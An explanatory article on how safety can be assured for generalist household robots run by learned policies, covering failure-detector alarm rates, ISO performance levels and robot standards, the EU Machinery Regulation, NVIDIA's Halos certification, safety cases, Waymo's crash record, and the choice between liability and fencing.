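In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, about 58% of attempts failed. With $\alpha = 20\%$ and $\beta = 35\%$, the formula guarantees that at least 71% of alarms are real. With the same detector, a better policy has a larger share of false alarms. For a robot that fails in only 1% of attempts, the formula guarantees only that at least 1.7% of alarms are real. If that robot does 30 tasks a day, it could interrupt its owner with about six false alarms a day and give one useful warning every ten days.

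Sinha and colleagues warn that too many requests can overwhelm human operators, add delays and defeat the purpose of an autonomous robot. Remote operators could answer the requests instead of the owner, but a company with 1,000 such robots would get about 6,000 false alarms a day. Answering them at three minutes each would take about 37 people working eight-hour shifts.

The company could raise the threshold to reduce calls, but it would then miss more failures. In the tests with GR00T, lowering the limit on false alarms from 20% to 15% cut the guaranteed share of failures caught early from 35% to 15%, and at 10% there was no guarantee. A person also needs time to look at the scene and answer while the robot is still holding the pan.

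## What do safety standards and regulators accept instead of a proof?

Factories have used dangerous robots for decades without proving anything about the programs that choose their movements. Engineers list the ways a particular installation could injure someone, then add protective devices, such as a switch that stops the arm when a gate opens. These devices work no matter what the program does, so the engineers mainly need evidence that the devices rarely fail.

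The European Union's Machinery Regulation follows the same approach. A manufacturer must define the machine's intended use and likely misuse, identify the hazards in both, and estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be. It must remove hazards through design where it can, add guards or protective devices where it can't, and warn users about the remaining risks. If the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet a requirement in full, the machine must come as close as possible. The law therefore requires the best available reduction in risk rather than a proof of safety.

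### Dangerous failures per hour

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for machine control systems, assigns each safety function one of five performance levels, based on how often it fails dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to work when needed, as when the contacts of a stop relay weld together.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one, on average, in |
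|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 hours |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 hours |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 330,000 hours |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 million hours |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 10 million hours |

The designer works out the required level from how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. If an injury could be serious, exposure is frequent and escape is unlikely, the function needs level e.

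The designer then calculates the failure rate from the parts. If a stop circuit has a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years, its hourly rate is

$$\frac{1}{100 \times 8{,}760} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6},$$

which is level c. Now suppose the robot has two such circuits, either of which can stop it, and a technician tests both once a year. The robot loses its stop function only if both fail in the same year. If they fail independently, the rate is about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. If 2% of failures disable both at once, for example because water gets into the cabinet, the total rises to $3.4 \times 10^{-8}$. The full procedure has further conditions, but this is how duplication can raise a function from level c to level e.

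The calculation works because relays wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure on many identical parts. Programming errors have no such rate, so safety standards control them with rules on how engineers write, review and test software. Neither approach covers a network that mistakes a crouching child for a cushion, because that can happen when no part has worn out and every line of code is correct.

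### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 applies these grades to industrial robots. The 2011 edition generally required every safety function to meet level d and to be designed so that no single fault could disable it. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition lists almost every conceivable safety function with a default level for each. The default is level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain might trigger. Level d is also the default for the function that limits a robot in reduced-speed mode to 250 mm/s. A designer can choose a different level but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

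The standard requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports. It also adds a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, whose controls usually need only level b.

For robots that work near people, the revision incorporates an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. Engineers can let a person guide the arm by hand, make the robot keep its distance, or limit the pressure and force of any contact. According to IDEC, which makes automation equipment, engineers can no longer approve a robot alone as "collaborative". They can approve only an application, which includes the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment.

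The workpiece matters because injury depends on pressure, which is force divided by area. If an arm presses a sponge against someone's hand with 50 newtons over 5 cm², the pressure is 10 N/cm². The same force through a 1 mm² knife point produces 5,000 N/cm². The limits in ISO/TS 15066 for a trapped body part ranged from 110 to 300 N/cm², so the arm could be approved for the sponge but not for the knife.

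### When a sentence chooses the application

The owner of a generalist robot chooses the workpiece and the task by speaking, after the engineers have finished their risk assessment. An instruction such as "Bring me the scissors" may therefore create an application that nobody has assessed. The maker could assess 200 instructions in advance and have the robot refuse all others, but the robot would then be much less general. It would also need a reliable way to tell which requests are on the list.

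Alternatively, the maker could assume the worst about the policy: that it might pick up anything the gripper can hold and move it as fast as the motors allow. The robot would then have to keep its distance from people. In simplified form, it must begin to stop when someone comes within

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s + C,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ its reaction time, $t_s$ its stopping time, $d_s$ its braking distance and $C$ an allowance for sensor errors and outstretched arms. With a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.4 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 m, $S$ is 1.1 m plus the allowance. As in the worst-case reachability calculation, the robot could never hand anybody a cup.

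A camera and a neural network could distinguish a hand from a plate at closer range, but the network would then be part of a safety function and would need a failure rate. Suppose it checks ten images a second and misses a person in one image out of 1,000. That is 36 misses an hour. If only four misses in a row are dangerous, and the errors are independent, the rate is

$$36{,}000 \times 0.001^4 = 3.6 \times 10^{-8} \text{ per hour},$$

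which would be level e. But the errors are not independent. If the network fails to recognise a child under a blanket, it will probably fail in every image until the child moves. The designer can't calculate the rate from the parts, as with relays, and measuring it would take millions of hours of testing.

### Robots that fall over without power

Most safety functions for industrial robots work by stopping the robot, but cutting the power to a two-legged robot can make it fall on someone. According to BSI, the British standards body, the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover the hazards of machines that have to balance. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. According to ISO, it was still a committee draft in June 2026, a stage normally followed by a public enquiry and a final vote. A second part, on applications, will come later.

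The draft covers only workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, and it excludes household robots. ISO 10218-1 also excludes household robots, because its scope leaves out consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). For robots outside industry, the draft refers to ISO 13482, a standard published in 2014, nine years before the first VLA.

China is moving faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported in October that the country's market regulator had approved six national standards for humanoids, including technical requirements for how the robots perceive their surroundings. Such requirements can make products comparable, but meeting them doesn't show how often a particular policy will hurt someone.

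### European law in December 2026

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Under its rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year.

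A fence or a software limit can keep a robot within its movement space, but a generalist robot's task is much harder to define. If the maker defines it as "housework", the risk assessment has to cover everything an owner might reasonably call housework. The regulation may not apply to every home robot, because it leaves many household appliances to EU rules on electrical and radio equipment.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, but an outside body must assess the six categories listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of these concern machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. It is debatable whether a network "evolves" if its weights stay fixed after training. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery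 Directive is being updated* interprets the wording as covering AI-based safety systems in general.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for the same products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved most of these requirements for machines into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write them, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from the same date. Those for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027. Machines will spend about 18 months under the Machinery Regulation before the detailed AI requirements have to apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime,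 and that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

The same law also clarifies that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation or convenience do not qualify. A learned person detector clearly has a safety function. A VLA sold for clearing tables may not, even though it controls where the robot moves knives. If the robot's maker uses an ordinary laser scanner for protection, it might be able to sell the robot without any outside assessment of the policy.

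### What NVIDIA has certified

Robot makers can now buy some of what they need for certification. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a set of computers, software and inspection services adapted from its work on driverless cars. These components were at very different stages.

| Component | Status at the announcement |
|---|---|
| Halos Core, the operating software | Certified to automotive safety standards, in early access for robots |
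| IGX Thor, the computer | Under inspection for readiness for certification |
| Safety processor inside IGX Thor | "Capable" of a grade with the same failure rates as level e |
| Software for safety cameras in the workplace | In early access. An outside agency had inspected one safety concept built with it |
| Person detection for Agility's humanoid, Digit | In development, with final certification still to come |

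"Capable" means that engineers can use the processor in a system of that grade, not that the finished robot meets it.

The inspected concept, which NVIDIA describes in its technical account, is for a forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's sensors often mistake cargo or the trailer walls for obstacles, so it slows down or stops. Cameras in the building therefore track people around the loading area. When the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is nearby, a simple program on the isolated safety processor switches off the forklift's own protection. The program switches the protection back on when somebody enters the area, or when a separate monitor detects a blocked camera, poor light or other unfamiliar conditions.

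This is a sensible design for a fixed place and a single task. It still depends on a learned detector. If the cameras failed to detect a worker, the forklift could run without its own protection. Homes have no fixed loading area, and few people would want cameras in every room.

NVIDIA also runs a laboratory that inspects how other companies integrate Halos into their products. An American accreditation body has confirmed the laboratory's competence and impartiality, and independent agencies issue the final certificates. These certificates cover the computer, its software and the protective functions around the policy, but none of them would show that a generalist policy chooses safe actions.

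Agility's progress shows how recent this work is. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. The company has since aimed to release a humanoid by the end of 2026 that can share a space with people but not work on the same task with them at the same time, according to Rocking Robots' *Humanoids Beyond the Hype*. Its chief executive has given early 2027 as the target for full commercial availability, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics Sharpens Safety Focus*.

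### An argument from evidence

When no standard lists the right safety functions, a maker can present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what such a case should cover for driverless cars and other autonomous products.

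A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each has evidence to support it. For the table-clearing robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe in homes without small children. The supporting claims could include these:

- The arm can't press hard enough to injure anyone. The evidence is a set of force measurements and the failure rate of the circuit that limits the force.
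- The robot does not carry hot or sharp objects close to people. The evidence is a number of test attempts and the record of a safety filter.
- The robot refuses requests outside its approved tasks. The evidence is a test with thousands of requests.
- The maker will learn of accidents and can stop the whole fleet. The evidence is a reporting system and a trial of the remote stop.

This format suits a generalist robot better than a fixed list of safety functions does, because it can combine proofs, tests and engineering judgement. It also makes gaps easier to find. For instance, an assessor could ask how the thousands of test requests compare with what owners say.

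The argument in a safety case can't be stronger than its evidence. If three of its claims are each supported at 95% confidence, the maker can be sure of only 85% confidence that all three are true. People who write a safety case also tend to look for evidence that supports it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and concluded that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

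### The comparison with driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best example of a learned system that regulators allow in public without a proof of safety. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). This is strong evidence that the cars reduce injuries on the roads where they drive.

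Even this record is barely long enough to conclude much about deaths. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. Waymo's miles also cover many versions of its software, not just the current one.

Despite the good average, California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several cars entered a construction closure, Fortune also reported. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The regulator responded by narrowing the operating conditions, and the cars continued to drive on city streets.

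No household robot has evidence comparable to Waymo's 270 million miles of driving. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that distance takes 13.5 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 home robots, each working two hours a day, would need nearly two years to work as many hours. Those hours would also be divided among the robots' tasks, with an average of 67,500 hours for each if there were 200.

Home robots also lack a human injury rate for comparison. Police and insurers record car crashes, and governments estimate how far people drive, so a self-driving car can be compared with human drivers. Hospitals record scalds and cuts, but nobody counts how many tables people clear without getting hurt. If a maker reported one injury in 100,000 hours, a buyer couldn't tell whether that was better or worse than doing the housework themselves.

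In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that companies expect humanoids to work without fences within 18 months, although the safety standards are not ready. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies data services to AI developers, told him that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems they need to learn from failures. Cass's company could profit from closing the gap, but the comparison of operating hours supports his claim.

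### Liability or a fence

Some people would let makers sell robots without a proof if accident rates are low and makers pay for the harm their robots cause. Society already accepts cars, ladders and human carers on these terms. Requiring a proof could also lead to deaths, for example if an elderly person who was denied a robot fell while reaching for a shelf.

Liability gives the maker a reason to improve safety even when no regulator has anticipated the hazard. Suppose a serious injury costs €500,000 in damages and a robot works 700 hours a year. At one injury per million hours, the expected cost is €350 a year for each robot. At one per 100,000 hours it is €3,500, which could eliminate the maker's profit. The law is also becoming more favourable to victims. A 2024 EU directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect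 when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove.

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability is a weak incentive when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes or is unlikely to be sued. Both may be true of a robotics start-up. A bad update can injure people in thousands of homes before the first case reaches court. If a robot serves spoiled food, the victim may never connect the illness with the robot. An insurer could require a safer design, but to set a fair premium it needs the injury rate, which nobody has yet measured.

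The stricter view is that a robot with an unproved policy should stay behind a barrier, as most industrial robots have done. A fenced robot needs no new safety evidence when its policy changes, and Amazon's Vulcan shows that a robot can do useful work in an area without people. Developers could also use such areas to collect the operating hours that home robots lack, although they would learn little in a warehouse about safety around toddlers.

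A home robot behind a fence couldn't do most of what people want from it, and a fence doesn't prevent every kind of harm. A robot working alone in a fenced warehouse can still leave a box of solvent beside a heater and start a fire that could spread beyond the fence. At home, a light, slow arm with a reliable force limit might be safe enough to touch people without a barrier, but the limit wouldn't prevent it from handing a child a cup of boiling tea.
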